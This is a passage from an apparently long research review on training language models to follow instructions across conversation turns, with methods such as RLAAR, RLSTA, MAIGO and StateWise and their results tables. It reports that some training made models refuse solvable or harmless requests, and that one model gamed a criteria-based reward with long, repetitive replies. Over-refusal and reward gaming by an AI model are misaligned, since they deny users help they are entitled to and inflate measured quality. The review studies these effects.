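The checker covers only the first factor, whether the reply meets the constraints. The second factor is how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request alone, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities that the untrained model gives to the reply's tokens. Simply rewarding higher probabilities made the model repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict.

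Their method, CALIF, instead rewards replies whose probability falls within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probabilities of those two answers, both calculated from the request alone, set the lower and upper limits of the range. During training, a reply within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A reply below the range gets the ordinary reward, and one above it gets nothing.

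With CALIF, the average IFBench pass rate rose to 34.6% and the quality rating stayed at 4.6. Protecting quality thus removed more than half of the gain in constraints met, although part of that gain had come from replies of little use. These experiments used single prompts, but persistence and relapse also fail to capture reply quality when a program computes them, so a conversation test needs to measure quality separately.

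### Rewarding a model for saying that information is missing

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLAAR, a method designed for the sharded tasks of Laban and colleagues. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, so RLAAR also rewards the model for abstaining when the question cannot be answered yet.

The researchers took 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems and split them into pieces. In each training conversation, the software reveals one piece per turn and the model replies every time. Its replies stay in the conversation, so an early guess can mislead it later, as in real use. Only the last reply earns a reward, in one of two ways:

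- In about 90% of the multi-turn conversations, the model eventually receives every piece. The reward is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if not.
- In the other 10%, the software withholds some pieces. The reward is 1 if the last reply contains the word "Abstain" and 0 if not.

At first, long conversations rarely end in a correct answer, so the model has little to learn from under GRPO. Training therefore follows a curriculum that starts with complete problems in one message. The average reward on these problems becomes the benchmark for later stages. The model then gets problems split into two pieces. Whenever its recent average reward reaches 80% of the benchmark, the software increases the number of pieces by one, up to five. In the last stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

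The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before training, after supervised fine-tuning on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and after RLAAR. The last row averages four ratios, each of which is the score when the pieces of a problem come in separate messages divided by the score when the same pieces come in one message.

| Task | In RLAAR's training data | One message, untrained | In pieces, untrained | In pieces, imitating Gemini | In pieces, RLAAR |
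|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 88.4 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
| Programming | Yes | 60.0 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| Database queries | No | 76.0 | 46.1 | 40.2 | 63.2 |
| Tool calls | No | 99.0 | 48.5 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
| Average ratio | | | 62.6% | 62.7% | 75.1% |

The largest gain, 17 points, came on database queries, which were not in the training data. The score on tool calls, also absent from training, rose by only 4 points and was still little more than half the model's score with one message. The pattern varies by model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points on tool calls, and the small Qwen3-1.7B gained about 1.

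Imitation barely changed the ratio but made the model worse at the last two tasks in both formats. For example, its database score with one message fell from 76.0 to 67.6. The ratio alone doesn't show this decline, because it stays about the same when both scores fall by similar proportions.

Li and colleagues also tested conversations that stopped before the model had enough information. Qwen3-8B recognised this in 33.5% of cases before training, 49.0% after imitation and 73.4% after RLAAR. However, rewarding abstention too often makes a model refuse problems it could solve. Li and colleagues varied the share of conversations with missing information when training Qwen3-1.7B.

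| Share of conversations with missing pieces | Average ratio | Correctly says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With no reward for abstaining, the model got better at solving complete problems but guessed more often on incomplete ones. At 50%, it abstained so readily that it did far worse than the untrained model when it had all the facts. Abstaining is far easier to learn than solving a problem, so the model defaults to it if it is rewarded too often. The curriculum also mattered, as the same model's ratio was 63.2% without it.

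RLAAR deals with missing facts, and its tests do not measure whether a model keeps following a standing instruction. When the user in the kettle conversation asks for an advertisement, the assistant should write one without waiting for every requirement, even though the user will add a word limit later.

### Using the single-message answer as an anchor

Abstaining also doesn't help when the user states a complete problem with a mistake in it and corrects it later. The model has good reason to answer the first message, and then has to abandon that answer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that models keep following their earlier reasoning whether or not it was right. In one conversation about the cost of physical therapy, the assistant invented an insurance policy that covered 80% of the bill, though the user never mentioned insurance. It kept applying the discount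 and gave a final answer of $600 instead of $3,000.

The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the causes of the failures they examined, and it attributed at least 70% to earlier replies rather than to a new error in the last one. They had selected problems that the models usually solved in a single message, so this share may not hold for harder ones. A model given eight attempts at the last reply usually produced at least one correct answer. That suits reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a correct response only if the model sometimes produces it.

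Their method, RLSTA, uses the model's own ability with complete requests as a guide. The researchers keep only conversations where the model does worse than it would with all the facts in one message. The model writes eight final replies to each of these conversations, and each reply earns:

R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rₛ = [ Πₜ π₀(yₜ | full request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]^(1/T)

Rᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Rₛ, the single-turn anchor, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the reply's T tokens, given the full request instead of the conversation. The invented insurance discount would score poorly because nothing in the user's facts makes it likely. The weight α is 1/8, so a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a correct one.

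The researchers trained each model on 500 or 600 conversations, all about school mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on three tests: mathematics problems given in pieces, programming problems given in pieces, and mathematics problems with corrected mistakes. The supervised and DPO versions learned from correct single-message answers placed at the end of the faulty conversations.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
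|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.9 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.0 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.8 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which uses only Rᵥ. The anchor added another 2 to 5 points. Offline DPO helped one model and harmed two, mainly because it made them worse at handling corrections. Scores on programming, which was not in the training data, rose by 18 points for Qwen3-4B but by only 4 to 7 for the others.

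In a harder test, the user gave a series of wrong details and then corrected them one by one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 79.4% after RLSTA. This test is closer than most in this area to a conversation in which the user changes instructions, although here the user corrects facts in a problem, not rules for later replies.

Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with the published RLAAR results for Qwen2.5-7B. The average ratio was 74.4% for RLSTA and 76.4% for RLAAR, whose training also included programming problems. RLSTA scored higher on mathematics and tool calls, and lower on programming and database queries. Prompting the RLSTA model to abstain when information was missing raised its ratio to 77.3%.

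RLSTA also did about as well when the researchers removed the answer checker and used only the anchor. That would make it useful for tasks without a single right answer, but Yoon and colleagues saw repetition when they rewarded probability directly, which suggests that a longer run could go wrong. MAIGO, covered in the next section, also takes its training signal from a cleaner version of the conversation.

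### How Apertus 1.5 and Rufus-Air use these methods

Developers of complete assistants usually combine several kinds of training. Apertus 1.5, for example, is a family of open models from a project led by two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then preference training.

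Most of the training on standing instructions happens in the supervised stage. In some conversations, the first message sets a rule for all later replies, and a program checks that the replies obey it. Another 30,000 dialogues contain a hidden trap, such as an early instruction that the user later relies on without repeating. One model plans the conversation and plays the assistant, and a second model checks the result so that the developers can discard any dialogue where the assistant falls into the trap.

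The reinforcement learning stage uses about 349,000 prompts, including 80,000 for instruction following with constraints checked by a program. The preference stage uses ratings from judge models instead. In the offline version, 24 models wrote replies and a large judge model rated them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. In the online version, Apertus wrote its own replies and a smaller judge rated only their helpfulness. Both versions paired the highest-rated reply with the lowest-rated one.

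| Training of Apertus 1.5 8B | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning and online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on IFEval without using a program to check constraints, and combining the two worked best. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of DPO to training on the model's own replies. That is plausible, but the judge, rating criteria and training settings also differed. The gains from reinforcement learning partly reflect overlap with the benchmarks, because its training prompts used constraint types from IFEval, which Multi-IF extends.

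In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut the average length of chat replies from 367 to 253 tokens. Preference training then raised it to 495 and increased the score on AlpacaEval, the test of chat quality, from 25.9 to 59.4, while both instruction-following scores stayed within a point. Preference training can therefore restore fuller answers after training with a checker. However, it also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

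Amazon's *Rufus-Air* includes multi-turn conversations in its reinforcement learning. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The instruction-following stage comes after training on reasoning and programming. This stage combines the 13,000 synthetic conversations described in the previous section with 14,000 single prompts, each containing two to six constraints. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the constraints and a Python function to check each one.

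In the conversations, a model playing the user tries to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions. Python functions check the final reply against the requirements that code can verify, and a judge model checks the rest, such as whether a recipe avoids an ingredient the user is allergic to. The reply earns a reward only if it meets every requirement. The developers removed prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time, and those that the larger model failed in all four attempts.

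| Test | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge (multi-turn) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF (complex, multi-turn and system-prompt instructions) | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The gain of nearly 25 points on MultiChallenge is the strongest sign here that reinforcement learning can improve instruction following across turns in a large model. The developers trained on both datasets together, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the conversations. When they also rewarded desirable but optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive replies that covered as many criteria as possible. Replies became shorter when the developers kept only the necessary criteria.

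A final preference stage used a reward model, a smaller network trained to predict which replies people prefer. The developers left instruction-following prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a reply met complex constraints. Apertus improved when trained with a judge on similar prompts, so the quality of the judge may determine whether preference training helps. The finished Rufus-Air scored 65.8 on MultiChallenge, ten points more than it had after the instruction-following stage, even though the later stages targeted tool use and general reply quality.

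## Training a model to answer as if it had a cleaner prompt

Context distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a prompt that leads to better replies, while the student gets only what it will have in real use. Training moves the student's probabilities for each possible next token closer to the teacher's. This gives the student a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives a whole reply a single score. The method needs neither a program to check answers nor good replies to copy.

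Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the technique to replace a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, that showed a model how a helpful assistant behaves. They trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the prompt as it had with it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the idea to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

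These early methods trained on fixed text, so they did not address exposure bias. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the replies. For a request x, a helpful context c and a student's reply y of T tokens, the loss is:

L = (1/T) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)]

Here qₜ is the student's probability distribution for token t given x and the reply so far, and pₜ is the teacher's distribution given x, the reply so far and c. The second sum runs over possible next tokens w. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match.

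Suppose the student has just answered the kettle question. It gives a 10% chance to adding the withdrawn closing phrase and 90% to stopping, while a teacher with a cleaner prompt gives the phrase 0.1%. The loss at that point is KL(q ‖ p) = 0.37, where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. The older methods used KL(p ‖ q), which would be 0.10. The newer order penalises the student more heavily for tokens that it is likely to write and the teacher is not.

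In one test, Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for answering medical questions into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After training, it scored 76.7% without the prompt, compared with 75.2% for the older kind of distillation. The trained model probably beat the prompted one because its training had also used questions from the same dataset. A frozen teacher worked better than one that changed with the student at every step, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scoring 56.8% and 50.0% respectively.

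Training instructions into a model's weights suits a developer's standing instructions, which are the same in every conversation. A user's word limit applies to only one conversation, so it should not be trained in. For conversations, researchers therefore give the teacher model a cleaner version of the prompt that the student model reads.

### Deleting the model's earlier replies

*MAIGO* treats the model's own earlier replies as the text to clean away. To test whether these replies do harm, the researchers had a model not trained with this method, apparently Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write the last reply of recorded sharded conversations twice, once with the earlier replies included and once with them deleted. The user's messages were the same both times.

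Deleting the earlier replies raised accuracy from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy also rose by 5.0 points on database queries and 5.5 points on Python functions, though the Python difference could be due to chance because there were only 164 problems. No weights changed, so the earlier replies must have been causing many of the failures.

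### How MAIGO trains the model

During training, the student writes every reply in sharded conversations. The teacher reads a different text, then assigns its own probabilities to the tokens the student wrote.

| Training step | What the student reads | What the teacher reads |
|---|---|---|
| Middle turn | The conversation so far, including its own replies | The user's messages so far |
| Final turn | The whole conversation, including its own replies | All the user's messages, then the complete task in a standard format |
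| Complete prompt | The complete task | The complete task |

The teacher's prompt never includes a correct answer, and at middle turns it does not include the complete task either. If it included the complete task, the teacher would favour replies based on facts the user had not yet given. In the snowball problem, for example, it might favour a calculation that uses the melting rate before the user has mentioned melting.

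The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After each step, each teacher weight becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the corresponding student weight, so the target moves slowly.

At the final turn, the loss is KL(q ‖ p), as in Ye and colleagues' method. At middle turns, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average, m:

m = (p + q) / 2

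JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

This is at most 0.69 for any token, so a few badly mismatched tokens cannot dominate a middle turn, as they could with KL, which has no upper limit.

The software also gives less weight to middle turns where the student and teacher disagree strongly. For each reply, it calculates δ, the average absolute difference between their log-probabilities for the tokens the student wrote. If δ̃ is the median of these values in the conversation up to that turn, the weight is:

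w = δ̃ / (δ̃ + δ)

A reply with a typical level of disagreement gets a weight of ½, and one with three times as much gets ¼. The researchers give less weight to replies with more disagreement because they consider the teacher's probabilities less reliable when the student has written something the cleaner conversation would not support. But these may also be the replies that most need correcting.

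To save computation, training uses only the final turn and one randomly chosen middle turn from each sharded conversation. The remaining 20% of training steps use complete prompts, so the student and teacher receive the same text, which helps preserve the student's existing abilities.

### Results against other kinds of training

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each method trained a separate LoRA adapter for each kind of task, with about 6,400 examples and 100 training steps per adapter. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and RLSTA, which adds the single-message anchor to that reward. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

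| Method | Tool calls, sharded | Mathematics, sharded | Database queries, sharded | Python, sharded | Average, sharded | Average, full delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.8 | 70.5 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| Supervised | 18.2 | 72.1 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 | 77.5 |
| GRPO | 21.5 | 73.2 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 55.2 | 79.0 |
| RLSTA | 24.5 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| MAIGO | 46.8 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 78.6 |

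MAIGO recovers half of the 26.5-point gap between sharded and full delivery, and more than half of its advantage over RLSTA comes from tool calls. In one recorded example, the user asks for a company's profit margin and debt ratio and supplies the figures one at a time. The untrained model's last reply contains no function call. The MAIGO model guesses some figures early but replaces them as the real ones arrive, and ends with both calls correct.

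The comparison may be unfair to GRPO and RLSTA. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was about a seventeenth of MAIGO's, and all three methods were trained for only 100 steps. More training might have narrowed the gap somewhat. Still, MAIGO plausibly does learn faster, because a target for every token carries more information per step than one score per reply.

Other models improved by similar amounts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's sharded average rose from 43.5% to 58.2%, compared with 47.9% for RLSTA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 50.7% to 66.1%, although the researchers did not train the baselines on that model. They also trained a single add-on for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four kinds of task. In one run, it averaged 68.3% with sharded delivery and 78.3% with full delivery, so a developer would not need a separate add-on for each kind of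 task.

Removing one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version gave these averages:

| Version | Sharded | Full delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| No middle-turn training | 61.6 | 79.2 |
| Same weight for every middle turn | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| No complete-prompt steps | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Final-turn teacher reads only the complete task | 65.9 | 77.6 |

Without training on the middle turns, the model still gains 8.8 of the 13.3 points, so most of the benefit comes from learning to write the last reply. The reliability weight seems to help, but the version without it probably gave every middle turn a weight of 1, about twice the usual weight in the full method. A smaller fixed weight might have done better.

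*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method that trains only the last reply, using a frozen teacher that reads the complete task. After training on 6,000 mathematics conversations, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sharded mathematics rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. GRPO reached 74.8%, and supervised fine-tuning made no difference. Prompting the model to start afresh before answering gave 72.8%, and prompting it to wait until it had all the facts gave 67.0%. Using a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised accuracy to only 69.9%. The teacher's advantage therefore seems to come from the cleaner prompt, and a different model's way of answering may be harder for the student to match.

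Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether training had made the model less dependent on earlier replies. They took complete mathematics problems and inserted a wrong solution as if the assistant had already given it. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%.

### Deletion and training compared

If the old replies are the problem, a developer could delete them instead of training the model. The next table compares the deletion experiment with MAIGO's main training results.

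| Task | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Gain | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 46.8 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.2 | 78.0 | 17.8 | 70.5 | 82.5 | 12.0 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 5.0 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 7.8 |
| Python | 74.4 | 79.9 | 5.5 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 4.6 |

The two halves of the table use different scoring, so the untrained model starts from different scores in each, and small differences between the halves mean little. In the training tests, another model decided whether each reply was an attempt at an answer and, for mathematics and database queries, found the answer within it. In the deletion experiment, a program scored the last reply directly.

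For mathematics, the researchers also scored a set of last replies before and after training. Accuracy rose 16.9 points, from 63.0% to 79.9%, while deleting the old replies from the untrained model's input raised it by 17.8 points. The gains were about the same in this comparison, which is the closest match between the two methods. Deletion is clearly better on tool calls, and training may be slightly better on database queries.

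Deletion also shortens the input. But the experiment deleted replies only before the last turn, from conversations that had already taken place. If software deleted them at every turn, the model's middle replies would change, and the user's next messages might too.

### When the earlier replies are needed

A wider test of the same idea found a much smaller benefit. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 sharded conversations. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 on Python functions, and DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 15. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures.

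The loss on Python conflicts with the small gain in the *MAIGO* experiment. The two studies used different models, and a placeholder may mislead a model where deletion would not. An earlier draft of a program can also be useful. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, 32% of the replacements helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation did not predict the effect, so deleting only the oldest replies would not solve the problem.

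Sharded tasks are also unusually well suited to deleting the assistant's earlier replies, because the user's messages contain every fact. In ordinary chat, the user may refer to something the assistant wrote. If the assistant ends a reply with "Shall I go on?" and the user answers "Yes", deleting the reply removes the text the model is supposed to continue.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 350 real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% asked for a specific change to an earlier reply, which a model can sometimes make from the user's messages alone. The other 33.1% referred to an earlier reply without specifying a change. For example, a user who had asked for references wrote that "the second one is not working". Deleting all earlier replies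 lowered the quality of Qwen3-4B's and GPT-5.2's answers, mainly on follow-up messages.

Keeping a one-sentence summary of each reply worked better. For three of the four models, GPT-5, as judge, rated the resulting answers as good as or better than those based on the full conversation. Summaries leave out many of the details that cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code using the method UMAP and later wanted t-SNE instead. With the old code still in its context, the model wrongly carried over a UMAP setting.

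A trained model still receives its earlier replies, so in principle it can use them, but the teachers in MAIGO and in Lin and colleagues' method do not receive them. If the training data included a user reply such as "Yes", the teacher would have to guess what it meant, and the student would learn to match the guess. Lin and colleagues ran one narrow check with a task that required information from an earlier assistant message, and their model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original tasks. Neither study tests ordinary conversations in which users refer back to replies in varied ways.

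### Changes that the user proposes and rejects

Deleting the assistant's replies also leaves withdrawn instructions in place, because those are in the user's messages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related case in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. In one conversation, a user who is buying four bags considers buying two instead. The correct total is $150 if the user goes ahead with the change and $300 if they drop it.

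Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 55.4% on ordinary sharded tasks. The average fell to 49.9% when the user accepted a change and to 47.4% when the user rejected one. Two messages that only clarified a requirement lowered it from 55.4% to 51.0%, so part of the loss comes from the extra discussion. But a rejected proposal also lowered the average from 91.7% to 84.2% when the whole task came in a single message, and the model's earlier replies cannot explain that drop.

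Chen and colleagues' training method, Intent-OPSD, gives a frozen teacher model a prompt that depends on whether the user accepted a proposed change to the task. If the user rejected it, the teacher receives the original task with no mention of the proposal. If the user accepted it, the teacher receives the revised task as if the user had wanted it from the start. The student receives the whole conversation and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the final answer. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points across four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters.

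The training and test tasks were different, but both used the same four scripted conversation patterns, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those patterns. Because the conversations were scripted, the researchers also knew which version of the task was in force. To train on freely worded conversations like the one about the kettle, a developer would first have to work out which rules still applied at each turn. That requires something like an accurate ledger, but only during training.

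## Experiments that try both approaches on the same model

Most studies of instruction adherence compare a method only with others of its own kind. GraphIF's developers tested it against memory systems and self-revision, while MAIGO's and RLAAR's developers compared theirs mainly with other training methods. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), which studies models whose answers change when a user rewords a prompt, notes a similar lack of controlled comparisons between families of methods but compares only training methods itself. Scores from separate papers cannot replace such comparisons, because the papers use different models, conversations and judges.

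A few experiments try both training-free methods and fine-tuning on the same model, using the same test. Of these, StateWise is the most similar to the kettle conversation, because its users withdraw instructions as well as add them.

### How StateWise tests and trains a model

Varshney and Yadav generated their conversations from scripted edits. In each message, the user adds, changes or withdraws a constraint, switches to an unrelated request, or returns to the earlier task. Each conversation lasts four to eight turns, includes at least one change or withdrawal, and has at most three constraints in force at once. The script determines which constraints apply at every turn, so a program can check every reply.

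A conversation counts as a success only if every reply follows all the constraints in force and none that the user has withdrawn. The main test has 300 conversations with 18 types of constraint. Six of these, including a ban on digits and a required postscript, never appear in training. The researchers set pass marks before each run and reported the tests that failed.

The first method tried was a training-free prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list, before each reply, the constraints in force and those withdrawn. Over 240 conversations, success fell from 0.275 to 0.088, persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, and relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162. The model's list was exactly right at only 0.3% of turns. It left out some constraints, took others from the content of the task, and never recorded a withdrawal. Qwen3.5-9B was far better at extracting constraints in the experiment by Wang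 and colleagues, but that was its only task, and there were no withdrawals to record.

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model in three stages, using LoRA:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,200 examples taught the model to follow single checkable instructions, to summarise a conversation as a list of current and withdrawn constraints, and to reply when given the correct list. The untrained model wrote the replies, and software discarded those that failed the checks.
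2. The model wrote its own lists and replies for new conversations. Software kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the reply met every current constraint without acting on a withdrawn one. The model then trained on the 9,920 turns that passed.
3. Preference training (DPO) used 931 pairs of the model's own replies. The better reply passed every check. In about 70% of pairs the worse reply acted on a withdrawn constraint, and in the rest it broke a current one. An extra term in the loss kept the better reply likely, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

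### What the ledger and the training achieved

In the training-free comparison, software placed a ledger of the rules in force before every user message. The software took the rules from the script, so the ledger was always correct.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, main test | Success | Relapse | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.799 |
| Untrained, with a correct ledger | 0.390 | 0.148 | 0.877 |
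| After the two supervised stages | 0.327 | 0.246 | 0.853 |
| After all three stages | 0.370 | 0.094 | 0.834 |

The ledger and full training raised success by similar amounts, and the two-point difference could be due to chance. The ledger did more to keep the model following current rules, while training did more to stop it acting on old ones. A real ledger would contain mistakes, so this test favours the training-free approach.

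The trained model writes a list before every reply, and software has to remove it, although the paper describes the model as needing no scaffolding at inference. After the two supervised stages, stopping the model from writing the list reduced its success to 0.240. The researchers do not report the main test result for the final model without its list. They gave the ledger only to the untrained model, so it is unclear whether combining training with the ledger would work better than either alone.

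### Why supervised training increased relapse

The two supervised stages nearly doubled relapse, and poor tracking does not explain it. With familiar types of constraint, the model's list was exactly right at 92% of turns, yet relapse still rose from 0.110 to 0.258. (With the unfamiliar types included, the list was right at only 51% of turns, so the paper's claim of almost perfect tracking applies only to familiar ones.)

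Varshney and Yadav attribute the increase in relapse to the fact that the training examples included no relapses marked as wrong. Their filter removed every relapse it could detect, and supervised training only makes the remaining replies more likely. Training on single prompts, with no withdrawals, also raised relapse, to 0.164, while raising persistence to 0.847. The training may have strengthened a general tendency to follow any instruction in the text, including withdrawn instructions, which remain there.

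A similar effect may explain why relapse reached 0.380 when the ledger also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. The researchers conclude that any prominent mention of an old rule, even a negative one, makes an 8-billion-parameter model more likely to act on it. However, after the first training stage, mentioning old rules in the model's own list did not detectably increase relapse, which was 0.254 with them and 0.276 without them.

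To find out what the preference stage contributed, Varshney and Yadav changed only the pairs.

| Preference pairs | Success | Relapse | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.246 | 0.853 |
| Both kinds, with better and worse swapped in half | 0.320 | 0.242 | 0.849 |
| Broken current constraints only | 0.317 | 0.284 | 0.881 |
| Relapses only | 0.343 | 0.142 | 0.827 |
| Both kinds | 0.370 | 0.094 | 0.834 |

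Swapping half the preference labels removed the benefit, so the extra training steps did not cause it. Training only on preference pairs about current constraints made relapse worse, as supervised training had. The model needed examples of relapse marked as wrong, and it did best when the pairs also covered mistakes on current constraints. The accuracy of its lists barely changed, so the preference stage improved how the model used them.

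The researchers did not apply preference training directly to the untrained model, so they cannot rule out that the supervised stages are unnecessary, or even do harm that the third stage has to undo.

### A second run, another model and new phrasings

Varshney and Yadav repeated the Llama training with a different random seed, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way. They also tested the first Llama model on new tasks in which the user phrased the edits differently.

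| Version | Llama, second run: success | Relapse | Qwen: success | Relapse | Llama, new phrasings: success | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.250 | 0.124 | 0.163 | 0.230 | 0.243 | 0.168 |
| With a correct ledger | 0.430 | 0.145 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.403 | 0.163 |
| After supervised stages | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.268 |
| After all three stages | 0.443 | 0.097 | 0.357 | 0.144 | 0.340 | 0.134 |

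Success rose by 10 to 19 points over the untrained model in these tests, compared with 8 in the original run. The evidence that relapse fell is weaker. The reduction is clear for Qwen, borderline with new phrasings, and small enough in the second Llama run to be due to chance. Because tiny numerical differences build up over several turns, the untrained Llama model's success differed by four points between runs on the same conversations, so only comparisons within a run are reliable.

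Training beat the ledger on both measures for Qwen, but the ledger had the higher success rate with new phrasings. The trained model had to interpret the unfamiliar wording, while the script gave the ledger the correct rules however the user phrased them.

### What the model lost, and a way to recover it

Training made the model worse on other instruction-following tests. On IFEval, the share of prompts where it met every constraint fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, it fell from 40.0% to 33.6% at the third turn. Most of the decline came from the supervised stages. StateWise trains on only 12 types of constraint, which exclude most of IFEval's 25.

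Varshney and Yadav tried to recover the lost ability by moving each weight part of the way back to its original value:

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weight and θ₁ the trained one. With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between the two. This requires no further training.

| Version | Success | Relapse | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.290 | 0.130 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
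| α = 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.152 | 70.6 | 40.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.397 | 0.125 | 68.6 | 37.4 |
| Fully trained | 0.370 | 0.094 | 66.0 | 33.6 |

The halfway model recovered most of the loss and had the highest success rate, but it relapsed about as much as the untrained model. On the main test, it was statistically indistinguishable from the untrained model with a perfect ledger. Neither intermediate setting met the researchers' target of staying within two points of the original model on IFEval while clearly reducing relapse. The researchers suggest mixing general instruction data into the training, but did not try it.

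### Why one ledger reduced relapse and another did not

ReBIND eliminated relapse on Qwen3-8B, whereas Varshney and Yadav's ledger left relapse about the same on the main test. But Llama must have been using the ledger, because persistence rose by eight points.

The most likely explanation is that the two methods leave different text around the list. ReBIND's specification replaces the conversation, but Varshney and Yadav's software adds the ledger to each user message and keeps the rest of the conversation. With their software, the model's input in the kettle conversation would still include the request for "Shall I go on?" and any earlier replies that ended that way.

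Zhu's scripts contain no assistant replies, so the model had no earlier behaviour of its own to copy.

Zhu's one-sentence reminder removed only about a third of the relapse while the old request was still in the context, which also suggests that the surrounding text matters. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of constraint, and Varshney and Yadav did not test a ledger that replaced the conversation.

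### Following a developer's system prompt

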